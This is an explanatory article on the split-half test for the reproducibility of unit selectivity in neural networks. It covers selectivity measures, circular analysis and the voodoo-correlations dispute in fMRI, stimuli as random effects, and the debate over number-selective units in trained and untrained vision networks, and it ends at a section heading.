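# Split-half reproducibility of unit selectivity in neural networks

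## Unit selectivity and the split-half test

A neural network consists of many small computing elements, called units, and each takes a numerical value, its activation, when the network processes an input. Researchers who want to know what a network has learned often examine units one at a time and report that some respond selectively to a word, a number or a grammatical rule. For example, *Discovery of Natural Language Concepts in Individual Units of CNNs* (Na, Choe et al., 2019) describes a unit for which the sentences that activated it most contained "legal", "law" and "legislative".

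A split-half test checks whether a unit's apparent selectivity depends on the particular inputs used to measure it. The researcher divides the inputs into two parts, runs the same analysis on each, and compares the results. Psychologists have assessed questionnaires and mental tests this way for over a century. The test matters in neural networks because researchers search so many units. A mid-sized language model has more than 100,000 candidate units, and about 1% of them would pass a significance test at the 1% level even if none responded to the concept being tested.

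### From text to a matrix of activations

A unit is one scalar component of a network's activations. In a transformer, the architecture of current language models, it may be a neuron in an MLP (the small feed-forward network inside each block) or one coordinate of the residual stream (the vector that each block adds to and passes on). Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, note that the literature uses "neuron", "feature", "expert" and "unit" for the same thing. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, use a broader definition that includes any scalar function of the input, such as a direction in activation space.

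Every analysis starts with a matrix that has one row per unit and one column per stimulus. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Language Network*, looked for units that respond to language by showing each model 240 sentences of twelve words and 240 strings of twelve non-words. LLaMA-3-8B has 32 blocks with 4,096 outputs each, so its matrix has 131,072 rows and 480 columns.

A network produces an activation at every token (a word or a piece of one), so the researcher first has to reduce each text to a single number per unit. There are three common ways:

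- Take the value at the last token. In a model that processes text from left to right, only the last position can depend on the whole sentence. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) follows this rule.
- Take the mean over all tokens, as Na and colleagues did and as *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025) does.
- Take the maximum over all tokens. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, compute it alongside a firing frequency, the share of tokens on which the activation is above zero.

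The choice between maximum, mean and last-token activation can decide the result. Suppose a unit reaches 10 on one word in the middle of a twenty-word sentence and stays at 0 elsewhere. Its maximum is 10, its mean is 0.5 and its last-token value is 0. The maximum also tends to rise with text length because a longer text has more positions, which is one reason to match lengths between conditions.

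Some studies, including *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2025), take the absolute value of each activation before comparing conditions. A unit with an activation of +3 for grammatical sentences and −3 for ungrammatical ones then shows no difference, although its sign separates them perfectly.

### Measures of selectivity

A unit's selectivity for a concept is how much more it responds to stimuli that have the concept than to other stimuli. Let m₁, s₁ and n₁ be the mean, standard deviation and number of the unit's activations for stimuli that have the concept, and let m₀, s₀ and n₀ be the same quantities for the other stimuli.

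| Measure | Formula | Scale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Difference of means | m₁ − m₀ | the unit's own activation scale |
| Cohen's d | (m₁ − m₀) / sₚ, with sₚ² = [(n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₀ − 1)s₀²] / (n₁ + n₀ − 2) | pooled standard deviations |
| d′ | (m₁ − m₀) / √[(s₁² + s₀²) / 2] | averaged standard deviations |
| Welch's t | (m₁ − m₀) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₀²/n₀) | standard errors |
| AUROC | P(a₁ > a₀) + ½ P(a₁ = a₀) | 0 to 1, with 0.5 for no separation |

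AUROC stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. In its formula, a₁ is the unit's activation for a random stimulus with the concept and a₀ is its activation for a random stimulus without it, so AUROC is the probability that a₁ is higher than a₀. If activations in both classes are normally distributed, AUROC equals Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A d′ of 1 then corresponds to an AUROC of 0.76, and a d′ of 2 to 0.92.

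The raw difference of means favours units with large activations, so it is a poor way to compare units. Na and colleagues divided it by the unit's range, its highest activation minus its lowest over all training sentences. Cohen's d and d′ divide by a standard deviation instead, which a single extreme sentence affects less.

When the two classes have the same number of stimuli, n, Welch's t is exactly d × √(n/2), and d equals d′, so all three rank the units identically. As the stimulus set grows, d settles at a fixed value while t keeps rising. With AlKhamissi and colleagues' 240 stimuli per condition, a d of only 0.2 gives a t of about 2.2, which looks significant. Halving the stimuli also reduces t by a factor of about 1.4, so a drop of that size does not indicate failure.

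The difference of means and AUROC can miss labelling errors when a concept is rare. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 metrics by deleting half of the correct concept labels at random, or by adding as many false ones, and checking whether the score fell. The difference of means and AUROC each failed one of the tests. For example, a unit might give 1 on the 10 stimuli out of 1,000 that have a concept and 0 on the rest. Removing five of the ten labels lowers the difference of means from 1 to 0.995 and AUROC from 1 to 0.9975, although the labels now cover only half of the stimuli the unit responds to. Intersection over union (IoU), the number of stimuli that both have the label and activate the unit, divided by the number that do either, drops from 1 to 0.5. IoU passed both tests, as did Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, the F1 score and the area under the precision-recall curve. The problem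 hardly arises for contrasts with equal classes, such as sentences against non-words.

### The procedure

1. Fix the reduction to one number, the selectivity measure and the rule for choosing units (for instance the top 1%) before looking at any scores.
2. Divide the stimulus set into halves A and B, with both classes present in each.
3. Compute every unit's selectivity on A, and separately on B.
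4. Compare the two results. The correlation across units between the A scores and the B scores is the split-half reliability. The share of units chosen on A that the same rule also chooses on B is the unit-set overlap.
5. For the units chosen on A, report the selectivity measured on B. This held-out selectivity is free of the inflation that comes from choosing and measuring on the same data, which can be large: Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, saw a d′ of about 6 fall to about 2.
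6. Repeat with many different splits and average, since any single division may be lucky or unlucky.
7. Run the same steps where there should be nothing to find, and compare.

Step 2 does not specify how to divide the items. A random split assigns each item to a half by chance. A grouped split keeps all items that share a word, template, passage, topic or source in the same half, so that B contains no items closely related to those in A.

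Step 7 usually takes one of two forms. In a shuffled-label null, the researcher randomly reassigns the condition labels and repeats the analysis to measure how much agreement arises without any real contrast. In an untrained-network baseline, the researcher runs the analysis on the same architecture with random or permuted weights to measure how much of the finding does not depend on learning.

Kryvosheieva and colleagues, for example, ran a split-half test on 67 grammatical phenomena. Each phenomenon had 1,000 pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. They split the pairs into halves of 500, ranked all residual-stream units by Welch's t on each half, and took the top 1%. Depending on the phenomenon, between 63% and 95% of the units chosen on one half were also chosen on the other. Two random draws of 1% of the units would share 1% of their members. For a shuffled-label null, they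 used only grammatical sentences and labeled half of them ungrammatical, and the overlap was 1.03%.

### Scores, sets and preferred concepts

"The finding replicated" can mean that the scores reproduced across all units, that the set of top units reproduced, or that a single unit kept its preferred concept. Sajjad and colleagues make a related distinction between methods that start from a concept and look for units ("neuron search") and methods that start from a unit and look for its concept ("concept search"). Overlap between sets of top units corresponds to neuron search, and the stability of a unit's preferred concept corresponds to concept search.

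Good agreement on one measure of reproducibility does not guarantee good agreement on another. For example, if the scores on the two halves follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.9, which most people would call excellent, the two top-1% sets share only about 54% of their members. At a correlation of 0.5, they share about 13%. Most units in the top 1% score close to the cut-off, so a small change in score is enough to push them below it.

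The correlation across units can also be low even when the most selective units are highly reproducible. If 1% of the units have a true t of 5 on each half, the rest have a true t of 0, and sampling error has a standard deviation of 1, the correlation is about 0.2, because 99% of the units contribute only noise. Yet the top-1% sets from the two halves share about 91% of their members. A researcher who looked only at the correlation would discard a real and reproducible set.

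A unit's preferred concept can change between halves even when its selectivity scores barely change. If its selectivity is 1.00 for cats and 0.98 for dogs, a tiny fluctuation can make it a "cat unit" on one half and a "dog unit" on the other. A unit may also prefer French on both halves but rank 5,000th in the network each time, which keeps it out of a top-1% set of 1,310 units.

Different claims require different kinds of agreement between the halves. A map of how selectivity varies across layers requires the selectivity scores to agree. A claim that certain units form a language network requires both halves to yield the same set of units. Naming a single unit after a concept requires its preferred concept to be the same in both halves.

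Even for sets, papers measure overlap in different ways, so the same result can be reported as different numbers. *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (2026) split its stimuli into two disjoint sets and found the top 15 features in each. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to re-express activations as many rarely active components. The paper reports an IoU of 0.58, with 19 features in the union. The two lists therefore shared 11 features, or 73% of each list.

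### The Spearman–Brown correction

A correlation between halves describes a measurement made with half of the stimuli, whereas a paper normally reports scores from all of them. Charles Spearman and William Brown independently published the adjustment for this in 1910:

r_full = 2r / (1 + r)

The Spearman-Brown correction assumes that each unit's score on a half is its true score plus an error due to the particular stimuli in that half. If the true scores vary across units with variance T and the errors with variance E, the correlation between halves is r = T/(T + E). Averaging the halves cuts the error variance to E/2, so the reliability of the full score is T/(T + E/2) = 2r/(1 + r). This is the correlation to expect between scores on the full stimulus set and scores on another set of the same size and kind. With r = 0.5 the corrected value is 0.67, and with r = 0.8 it is 0.89.

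The correction is appropriate when the halves are equal in size and similar in make-up, their errors are independent, and the scores being used come from the full set. The derivation is exact for the difference of means if each class is also divided equally, and approximate for d, t and AUROC. Related items that fall in different halves violate the independence assumption and raise r, which the formula then raises further.

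A negative r is a separate problem because the formula can give values below −1. For example, r = −0.5 gives −2. *Measuring Psychological States Through Semantic Projection* (2026), which splits each person's written answer into alternate words or phrases, applies the formula only to positive correlations and otherwise treats reliability as undefined.

Held-out selectivity needs no correction because the value measured on B is already the quantity of interest. The formula also does not apply to unit-set overlap, which is a proportion and cannot be decomposed into T and E.

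### Why a unit differs from a voxel

Much of the vocabulary of unit selectivity comes from brain imaging, and borrowing it can mislead here. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) records activity in voxels, small cubes of brain tissue. A voxel's response to the same picture varies between presentations because the scanner is noisy and the participant's attention wanders. Tarhan, in *FAQ*, describes a method that she and Talia Konkle developed for keeping only reliable voxels. The odd-numbered and even-numbered scanning runs contain the same stimuli. Tarhan and Konkle estimate each voxel's response to every stimulus condition separately from each set of runs, then correlate the two response profiles.

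A network without random components gives the same activation every time it gets the same input, apart from rounding in the hardware. Repeating Tarhan's procedure on it would therefore yield a correlation of 1 for every unit whose response varies across stimuli, even in an untrained network. Only the choice of stimuli can differ between the halves, so a split-half test on a network measures generalisation across stimuli, not measurement noise.

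The correlations also differ in that Tarhan computes one coefficient per voxel, across conditions, whereas the split-half reliability of selectivity is one coefficient for a whole set of units, across units. Tarhan recommends at least 15 conditions because the coefficient is unstable with fewer. If each category has several examples, one can compute a coefficient for each unit by averaging its response over each half of the examples in every category, then correlating the two sets of averages across categories. Even then, the two halves contain different stimuli.

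So a reader cannot tell from the name "split-half" alone what a study tested. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) randomly divides human participants who judged the same items into halves 1,000 times, and compares the corrected correlations with a permuted-label null. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) divides repeated trials of language models, in a setting where outcomes do vary from trial to trial. It runs 20 trials per question with irrelevant context and 20 without, and measures how much the context changes performance on each question. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, the correlation between random halves of the trials averages 0.73. The least consistent model has a correlation of 0.60, or 0.75 after applying the Spearman–Brown formula. This test is much closer to Tarhan's than to a test of unit selectivity.

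### A current criterion: the parity split

*Anatomy of Post-Training* contains an unusually explicit pass-or-fail rule. Bhalla and colleagues study which concepts a preference dataset would teach a model to favour. Each row of the dataset has a prompt, a response that raters or a scoring procedure chose, and one that they rejected. The researchers group the features of a sparse autoencoder into 814 feature clusters, and the rows into 512 data clusters by the topics of the responses.

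In each row i, a feature scores +1 if it fires on more than 1% of the tokens in the chosen response but not in the rejected one, −1 in the reverse case, and 0 otherwise. The signed disparity u for row i and feature cluster m is the average of these scores over the features in the cluster. The effect Δ for data cluster k and feature cluster m is the mean of u over the rows in the data cluster minus its mean over the other rows. The criterion applies to Δ, so it tests pairs of data and feature clusters rather than single units.

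The split goes by row number: even rows form half A and odd rows half B. Each half gives its own effect, Δ^A and Δ^B. A sign-consistency indicator SC equals 1 if both effects exceed 10⁻⁶ in absolute value and have the same sign, and 0 otherwise. The minimum-effect score is

Δ^min = min(|Δ^A|, |Δ^B|)

By default, the viewer shows only pairs with SC = 1, at least 10 features in the feature cluster and at least 25 rows in the data cluster. It ranks them by Δ^min, so a pair with effects of 0.30 and 0.02 ranks below one with 0.10 and 0.09, despite having a higher average. Neither formula depends on clusters, so a researcher could apply both to a single unit by using its difference of means on each half as Δ^A and Δ^B.

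The sign condition is weak on its own. A pure-noise effect has the same sign on both halves about half the time, and the threshold of 10⁻⁶ excludes little besides exact zeros. If no real effect existed, about 208,000 of the 512 × 814 = 416,768 pairs would pass by chance before the size filters. Most of the protection against noise therefore has to come from the ranking by Δ^min. Bhalla and colleagues introduce the split because rows that share topics, templates or sources can inflate the Welch statistic, but splitting by row number does not keep such rows together. If a file lists related rows next to each other, the odd/even split puts them in opposite halves.

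## Selection bias and the sampling of stimuli, as understood before 2019

Split-half tests guard against two mistakes that psychologists and neuroscientists knew about well before anyone applied the tests to language models. The first is to search thousands of measurements for an effect and then estimate its size from the same measurements, which makes the estimate too high. Neuroscientists argued about this in 2009, mostly in connection with brain scans. The second is to draw a conclusion about nouns or faces in general from the few that a study usually tests. Psycholinguists had worried about this problem with words since the 1960s.

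### Circular analysis

Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, define "double dipping" as using the same data to select what to analyse and then to analyse it. This distorts the result unless the reported statistic is independent of the selection criterion when there is no effect. They checked all 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008 and found at least one such analysis in 57 (42%). Another 20 papers gave too little detail to judge. They did not conclude that the 57 papers were wrong, since the distortion may be small and a paper's main claim may not depend on the affected analysis.

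One of their demonstrations shows that splitting the data does not prevent selection bias if all of the data has already been used to select voxels. Volunteers looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether the object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The researchers used all the scanning runs to pick voxels in the inferior temporal cortex that distinguished any two conditions at p < 0.001. They then trained a simple classifier on the odd runs and tested it on the even ones. The classifier identified both the type of object and the judgment task with more than 90% accuracy, but it did just as well when they replaced the brain data with random numbers. When they chose the voxels without using the test runs, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real data, accuracy fell to chance for the task and to about 75% for the type of object, which was still significantly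 above chance.

Selecting units can also introduce bias. If a researcher ranks all units on the full stimulus set, keeps the top 1% and then compares their scores on two halves, the halves will agree even in pure noise, because both contributed to the ranking. Cross-validation repeats the split many times, and the researcher has to choose the units again for each split.

A second demonstration shows that selection can bias later tests even when the selected effect is real. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a block of 100 voxels that was equally active in conditions A and B and inactive in C and D. They located the block by comparing A with D, with a proper correction for multiple tests, and then used the same data to compare A with B. The second test was significant at the 5% level in 20 of 100 simulations, although the true difference was zero. Voxels were more likely to be selected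 if random error raised their measured response in condition A, and the same error then inflated the difference between A and B. By the same logic, if someone selects units for preferring French to English and then reports from the same sentences that these units also prefer French to German, the second result is partly biased.

Selecting units can bias a later comparison even when the selection criterion looks unrelated to it. For example, suppose units are selected by their total response to A and B, then tested for whether they respond more to A than to B. If there are fewer stimuli for B, its mean is noisier, so the selected units tend to have upward errors in B and the difference A − B comes out too low.

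### The dispute over brain–behaviour correlations

The public argument started from a different puzzle. Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, had noticed studies that reported correlations above 0.8 between people's personality scores and activity in some part of their brains. Measurement error limits how high such a correlation can go:

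r_observed = r_true × √(reliability₁ × reliability₂)

"Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition" (Vul et al., 2009) put the reliability of personality scales at about 0.8 and that of fMRI at about 0.7, so even a perfect underlying relationship should give an observed correlation of only about 0.74. To find out why many published correlations were higher, Vul et al. sent out a survey on how the correlations in 55 articles had been calculated and received answers for 53. In 28 of those, the researchers had picked voxels because they correlated with the personality measure, then used the same data to report the correlation in those voxels.

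Vul and colleagues simulated selecting voxels and measuring their correlation on the same data. With random numbers for 10 subjects and 10,000 voxels, the simulation produced correlations of about 0.8. As another illustration, they reported that temperatures at a weather station on Adak Island, Alaska, correlated at −0.87 with a set of stocks, which they had found by searching 3,315 stocks over 10 trading days. For brain scans, they proposed choosing voxels with half of the runs and measuring the correlation in the other half, which is equivalent to held-out selectivity.

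Lieberman, Berkman and Wager (2009) defended the studies in *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo*. They argued that a search of the whole brain is a valid single-step test of which regions correlate with a trait, and that plotting the correlation afterwards merely describes the result. In *Reply to comments on "Puzzlingly high correlations in fMRI studies"*, Vul and colleagues accepted that a properly corrected search can establish that a correlation is not zero. They objected to the reported size, and pointed to articles that had treated it as meaningful. One had compared a circular estimate of 74% of variance explained with 16% for an ordinary questionnaire.

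By then nobody in the exchange denied that the estimates were inflated, but they disagreed about whether the inflation was large. Vul and colleagues knew of one reanalysis with independent data, by Poldrack and Mumford, in which a correlation fell from about 0.81 to about 0.56, reducing the variance explained from 66% to 31%. A single case cannot show how much inflation is typical, but this drop is substantial.

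Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, agreed that the correlations were inflated but blamed small samples and strict significance thresholds. Suppose the true correlation is 0.4 and a study tests 20 people at p < 0.005. The study has a 13% chance of getting a significant result. Only correlations of about 0.6 or more reach significance, so every significant result is an overestimate, and their average is 0.69. This inflation occurs without double dipping, even if the researcher chose the brain region in advance, as long as readers pay attention only to the significant results.

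Yarkoni's explanation and that of Vul and colleagues are more compatible than the exchange suggests. Both describe selecting noisy measurements by size and then reporting the size from those same measurements. Lazar (2009), in *Discussion of "Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies"*, called the problem a type of selection bias, neither new nor unique to fMRI. A split-half test therefore has to report the held-out selectivity of every unit chosen on half A, because keeping only the units that are significant again on half B would reintroduce the bias.

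Yarkoni also warned that low power makes effects look more localised than they are. If a trait correlated at 0.3 with activity in half of the brain, a study of 20 people would probably find one or two small regions with correlations of 0.75 to 0.80. Similarly, if thousands of units in a neural network responded weakly to a concept, a study with few stimuli and a strict cut-off could find a handful that appeared highly selective.

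*Everything you never wanted to know about circular analysis* is a later question-and-answer paper by Kriegeskorte, Lindquist and three colleagues, who held differing views. They agreed that circular estimates are not useful measures of effect size, but disagreed on whether a paper may print them with a warning. Thomas Nichols objected that two runs from the same person share that person's peculiarities, so splitting runs does not give two independent samples of people. The five agreed that for two data sets to count as independent, a conclusion about people in general needs different people in each set, whereas a conclusion about the people in the study needs only separate runs.

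The same reasoning applies to networks. A study must use different sentences in the two halves to support a conclusion about sentences in general, and it must test more than one model to generalize to language models.

### Regression to the mean: an illustrative example

In a simple case, the size of the inflation can be calculated from the normal distribution. In this hypothetical example, a network has many units, and the stimulus set is split into halves A and B, each containing 20 stimuli with a concept and 20 without. For small effects, the standard error of Cohen's d is about √(2/n), where n is the number of stimuli per condition, which gives √(2/20) ≈ 0.316.

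If no unit is selective, every true d is 0, and the scores on A are roughly normal with a standard deviation of 0.316. The top 1% of a normal distribution lies more than 2.326 standard deviations above the mean, and its average is φ(2.326)/0.01 = 2.665 standard deviations above the mean, where φ is the standard normal density. The chosen units therefore have an average d of 2.665 × 0.316 = 0.84 on A, the half used to choose them. By the usual convention, a d of 0.8 counts as a large effect. The sampling errors on B are independent of those on A, so the same units average 0 on B and the unit-set overlap is 1%.

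Now suppose that the units do differ, and that their true d values are normal with mean 0 and the same standard deviation as the noise. In the notation of the Spearman–Brown derivation, T = E = 0.1. The scores on A have a standard deviation of √0.2 = 0.447, and the top 1% average 2.665 × 0.447 = 1.19. For a unit that scored x on A, the expected true value is

x × T / (T + E) = x / 2

Because the errors on B average zero, a unit that scores x on A has an expected score of x/2 on B, equal to its expected true selectivity. The chosen units therefore average 0.60 on B, half their average on A. This drop is regression to the mean.

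T/(T + E) is the split-half reliability, so under these assumptions the chosen units' average held-out selectivity is their average score on A times that reliability. The expected overlap between the two sets of units is the probability that two standard normal variables whose correlation equals the reliability both exceed 2.326, divided by 0.01. A reliability of 0.5 gives the 13% mentioned earlier.

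With 200 stimuli per condition in each half, the standard error falls to 0.1 and E falls to 0.01. If the true effects are unchanged, the correlation between halves rises to 0.1/0.11 = 0.91.

| Stimuli per condition in each half | True effects | Top 1% on A: average d on A | The same units: average d on B | Unit-set overlap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | none | 0.84 | 0 | 1% |
| 20 | standard deviation 0.316 | 1.19 | 0.60 | 13% |
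| 200 | none | 0.27 | 0 | 1% |
| 200 | standard deviation 0.316 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 56% |

The average d is nearly the same with 20 stimuli and no real effects (0.84) as with 200 stimuli and real effects (0.88), so only the scores on B distinguish the two cases.

With 20 stimuli and real effects, the units chosen on A have an average true selectivity of 0.60, yet 87% of them drop out of the top 1% on B. A researcher who saw only this low overlap might wrongly conclude that the units were not selective. Using more stimuli also improves the choice of units. Those chosen with 200 stimuli have an average true selectivity of 0.80, close to the 0.84 average of the 1% of units with the highest true selectivity.

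The inflation grows as selection gets stricter. If no unit is selective and a researcher picks the best of the 131,072 units in LLaMA-3-8B, that unit's expected d on A is about 1.4, assuming the errors of different units are independent. With 20 stimuli, the exact distribution of d has somewhat heavier tails than the normal, so all of these figures are slightly too low.

Regression to the mean can occur even when no one is looking for selective units. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes a hypothetical experiment in which a manipulation has no overall effect on a population of neurons. When the researchers group the neurons by their activity before the manipulation, activity in the low group appears to increase. Some of those neurons were in the low group only because their activity had dipped by chance, and it returned to its usual level afterwards.

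### Stimuli as a random factor

The worked example assumed that the stimuli were a random sample and that other stimuli would have given somewhat different scores. For a long time, researchers who ran experiments on language analyzed their data as if the participants were a sample of people but the words were the only ones that existed. Herbert Clark, a psychologist, named this the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy" in 1973. Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, illustrate it with two possible titles for the same paper. In one, a brain region responds more strongly to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak". In the other, it responds more strongly to nouns than to verbs. The usual analysis supports only the title about the six words, but most researchers would choose the one about nouns and verbs.

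The remedy is a mixed model, a regression in which some effects are fixed and others are random draws from a population. Westfall and colleagues model the response Y of participant i at time t as

Y_it = β₀ + (β₁ + p₁ᵢ)X₁ᵢₜ + (β₂ + p₂ᵢ)X₂ᵢₜ + Σⱼ sⱼxᵢⱼₜ + eᵢₜ

X₁ and X₂ are the expected time courses of the response to the two categories, β₁ and β₂ are the average strengths of those responses, and p₁ and p₂ are each participant's deviations from those averages. The term sⱼ is the random effect of stimulus j, x is the expected time course of the response to that stimulus, and e is the remaining error. The standard fMRI model leaves out the sum over stimuli, so it treats every noun as producing the same response.

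Let n be the number of participants, m the number of stimuli, and V_e, V_p and V_s the variances due to error, participants and stimuli. In simple balanced designs, leaving out the stimulus effects understates the variance of the estimated difference by a factor of roughly

(V_e + mV_p + nV_s) / (V_e + mV_p + V_s)

and inflates the z-score by the square root of that. The n in the numerator means that testing more people on the same stimuli makes the problem worse, whereas more stimuli make it better.

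Westfall and colleagues reanalysed scans of 111 people who had looked at 20 faces and 3 geometric shapes. In the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, the z for a stronger response to faces than to shapes fell from 26 under the standard model to 2.8 with random stimulus effects. The z for the difference between angry and fearful faces fell from 3.3 to 0.7, which is no evidence of a difference. Across 100 brain regions, the number with a face-versus-shape z above 3 fell from 59 to 2.

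These reductions are so large partly because the task had so few stimuli. Another task in the same project used arithmetic problems from a pool of more than 7,000, and its average z fell by only 4%, from 8.47 to 8.12. In a language condition where nearly everyone heard the same six stimuli, the average z fell by 45%.

For one unit in a network without random components, the model becomes much simpler:

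aⱼ = β₀ + β₁cⱼ + sⱼ

Here aⱼ is the activation for stimulus j, and cⱼ is 1 if the stimulus has the concept and 0 if not. All the variation within a class comes from the stimuli. Welch's t, calculated across stimuli, uses this variation as its error term, so a researcher who tests a unit this way therefore treats the stimuli as a sample.

The fallacy comes back when the rows of the analysis are not separate items. Suppose a researcher puts 10 words into 100 templates and runs a t-test on the 1,000 sentences. For word j in template k, the appropriate model is

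aⱼₖ = β₀ + β₁cⱼ + wⱼ + tₖ + eⱼₖ

with random effects w for words and t for templates. Adding templates averages out t and e but leaves w untouched, because there are still only 10 words. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, found dependent observations treated as independent in 12% of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience*, and suspected it in another 36%. The effective number of independent items in such data can be far below the number of rows.

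Training many copies of a network does not solve this either. If a researcher shows the same 20 stimuli to 100 copies and tests the result across copies, the copies take the place of the participants, and the z-score is inflated as the formula describes.

An analysis does not have to treat stimuli as random effects if the experiment uses every stimulus to which the conclusion applies. Westfall and colleagues give the example of a study of single-digit numbers that shows all of them. For most concepts, showing every stimulus is impossible, so the claim depends on stimuli that nobody tested.

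### Stimuli that nobody showed

In 2005, Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported the best-known case, a neuron in a human brain that responded selectively to pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston. Researchers call such neurons concept cells, because they respond to a particular person or thing across different pictures of it. In *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?*, Gale, Martin and Bowers (2018) point out that the participant saw only about 100 images. They cite a 2006 estimate by Waydo and colleagues that between 50 and 150 other images would have activated the cell.

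The estimate is consistent with the recording. If 1% of all the pictures a person might see would drive a cell, the chance that 99 random pictures include none of them is 0.99⁹⁹, or 37%. So a cell that responds to many unrelated things can easily appear to respond to only one person.

A split-half test would not have revealed that other pictures also drive the cell, because those pictures would be missing from both halves. With several pictures of Aniston in each half, the cell would respond only to those pictures, and its held-out selectivity would be excellent. Held-out selectivity supports a claim about stimuli like those in the set, but whether a name such as "Jennifer Aniston cell" is right depends on how the cell responds to stimuli the set left out.

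Gale and colleagues argue that an artificial network can be small enough to test on all of its stimuli. They trained networks with one hidden layer to sort strings of 500 bits into 10 classes, usually with 50 strings per class. The strings in each class shared a block of ones and were otherwise random. They counted a hidden unit as selective only if its activations for one class did not overlap at all with its activations for the other nine. For a given class, the probability of this happening by chance is about 4 × 10⁻⁷¹, yet up to about 10% of the hidden units usually met the criterion.

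When Gale and colleagues randomly switched off more of the bits in the shared block, fewer units were selective, and with about 40% of the bits off, none were. This suggests that the units had responded to what the members of a class had in common.

The experiment covered every string in the task, but in the standard set-up the networks saw only 500 of the 2⁵⁰⁰ possible 500-bit strings. A unit that perfectly separates those 500 might respond quite differently to the rest. Gale and colleagues acknowledge that experimenters and reviewers have to decide what counts as a reasonable set of test data, and they give an example of why this matters. If every photograph of a tank in a data set also has a blue sky, a unit that detects blue sky looks exactly like one that detects tanks. It would look like a tank unit under any split of those photographs, random or grouped. Only photographs of tanks under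 grey skies, or of blue skies without tanks, could reveal the difference.

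## Number-selective units in trained and untrained vision networks, from 2019

Number is hard to isolate in pictures because an image with more dots usually also has more dot area, more edges or tighter spacing. A unit that responds to one of those properties can be mistaken for a number detector. Since 2019, researchers have disagreed over whether networks never trained to count contain units that respond to number itself. Both sides ran almost the same test on almost the same network, so they disagree mostly about what the test measures.

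### Number detectors in an object-recognition network

In *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019) looked for artificial units that respond like number neurons, brain cells that fire most for a preferred number of items. They trained a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, to sort 1.2 million photographs into 1,000 categories. The network reached 49.9% accuracy on new photographs. They then removed the classification stage and recorded the responses of the layer before it, which has 37,632 units (768 filters at each of 49 positions).

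Their test images showed 16 different numbers of items (1, 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 30) in three stimulus sets:

- In the standard set, all dots had roughly the same radius, about 7 pixels.
- In the first control set, the total area of the dots stayed at 1,200 pixels and the average distance between them at 90 to 100 pixels, whatever the number.
- In the second control set, the items were circles, ellipses, rectangles and triangles. For numbers above four, the outline around the whole group was always a pentagon of the same circumference.

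There were seven images for each of the 48 combinations of number and set, or 336 in all, to match the experiments on monkeys.

Nasr and colleagues ran a two-way analysis of variance (ANOVA) on each unit's responses, testing for an effect of number, an effect of stimulus set, and an interaction, meaning that the effect of number differs between sets. They called a unit number-selective if the effect of number was significant at p < 0.01 and the other two effects were not significant. The last two conditions are meant to exclude units that follow some other visual property. For example, a unit that responds to total dot area would show an interaction, because it would respond more to higher numbers in the standard set but not in the first control set.

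By this criterion, 3,601 units (9.6%) were number-selective. Each had the highest average response to one preferred number, and its response fell off gradually on either side. Small numbers were preferred most often, with 1,110 units preferring one item and only 19 preferring 22. The tuning curves were more symmetric on a logarithmic scale than on a linear one, as they are in animals. DeWind had reported similar units in another object-recognition network a month earlier, in *The number sense is an emergent property* (2019).

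Nasr and colleagues also trained a small second network to judge from the selective units' responses whether two images contained the same number of dots. It was right on 81% of new image pairs, where chance is 50%. This shows that the 3,601 units carry information about number in images that were not used to select them. However, an equal number of units that failed the criterion might have done just as well, so the result does not show that the criterion picked out more informative units.

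### More images and untrained weights

In *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Zhang and Wu objected that 336 images were far too few to test 37,632 units. They repeated the ANOVA with 5 to 100 images for each combination of number and set. The share of selective units fell from 9.6% with 7 images to about 2% with 20, and reached zero with 80.

Zhang and Wu then gave the same architecture random weights, drawn uniformly between −0.1 and 0.1, and ran the original test with 7 images per combination. In this untrained network, 12.8% of the units were number-selective, more than in the trained one. The average tuning curves of these units had peaks like those of the monkey neurons. The share of selective units also fell quickly as the number of images grew. They concluded that the number detectors were an artefact of the small sample.

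Zhang and Wu next trained the architecture to name the number of dots. The trained network, Nu-Net, was right on 95.6% of new images of the same kind, and 68.4% of its units passed the ANOVA criterion. About 60% still passed with 100 images per combination, so units can meet the criterion in a large sample. When Zhang and Wu made the sizes of the objects vary 50% more than in training, no unit passed with 100 images per combination. Nu-Net still chose the right number out of 16 in 64.2% of those images, so a network can have information about number even when none of its units pass.

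The machine-learning conference NeurIPS accepted the paper and published its four reviews. The reviewers found the critique convincing, and one called it "imperative to publish". The same reviewer questioned the focus on single units, since a network could represent number in a pattern across many units, and suggested training a simple classifier on the whole layer instead. Another asked whether the architecture of convolutional networks might support some estimate of number without training.

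Most of the reviewers' doubts were about a claim that Nu-Net had learned to subitize, or recognise small numbers at a glance. The NeurIPS meta-review recommended accepting the critique and asked for a weaker claim, that the network handles changed images better when the numbers are small. The published abstract contains the weaker claim.

### Why the count falls

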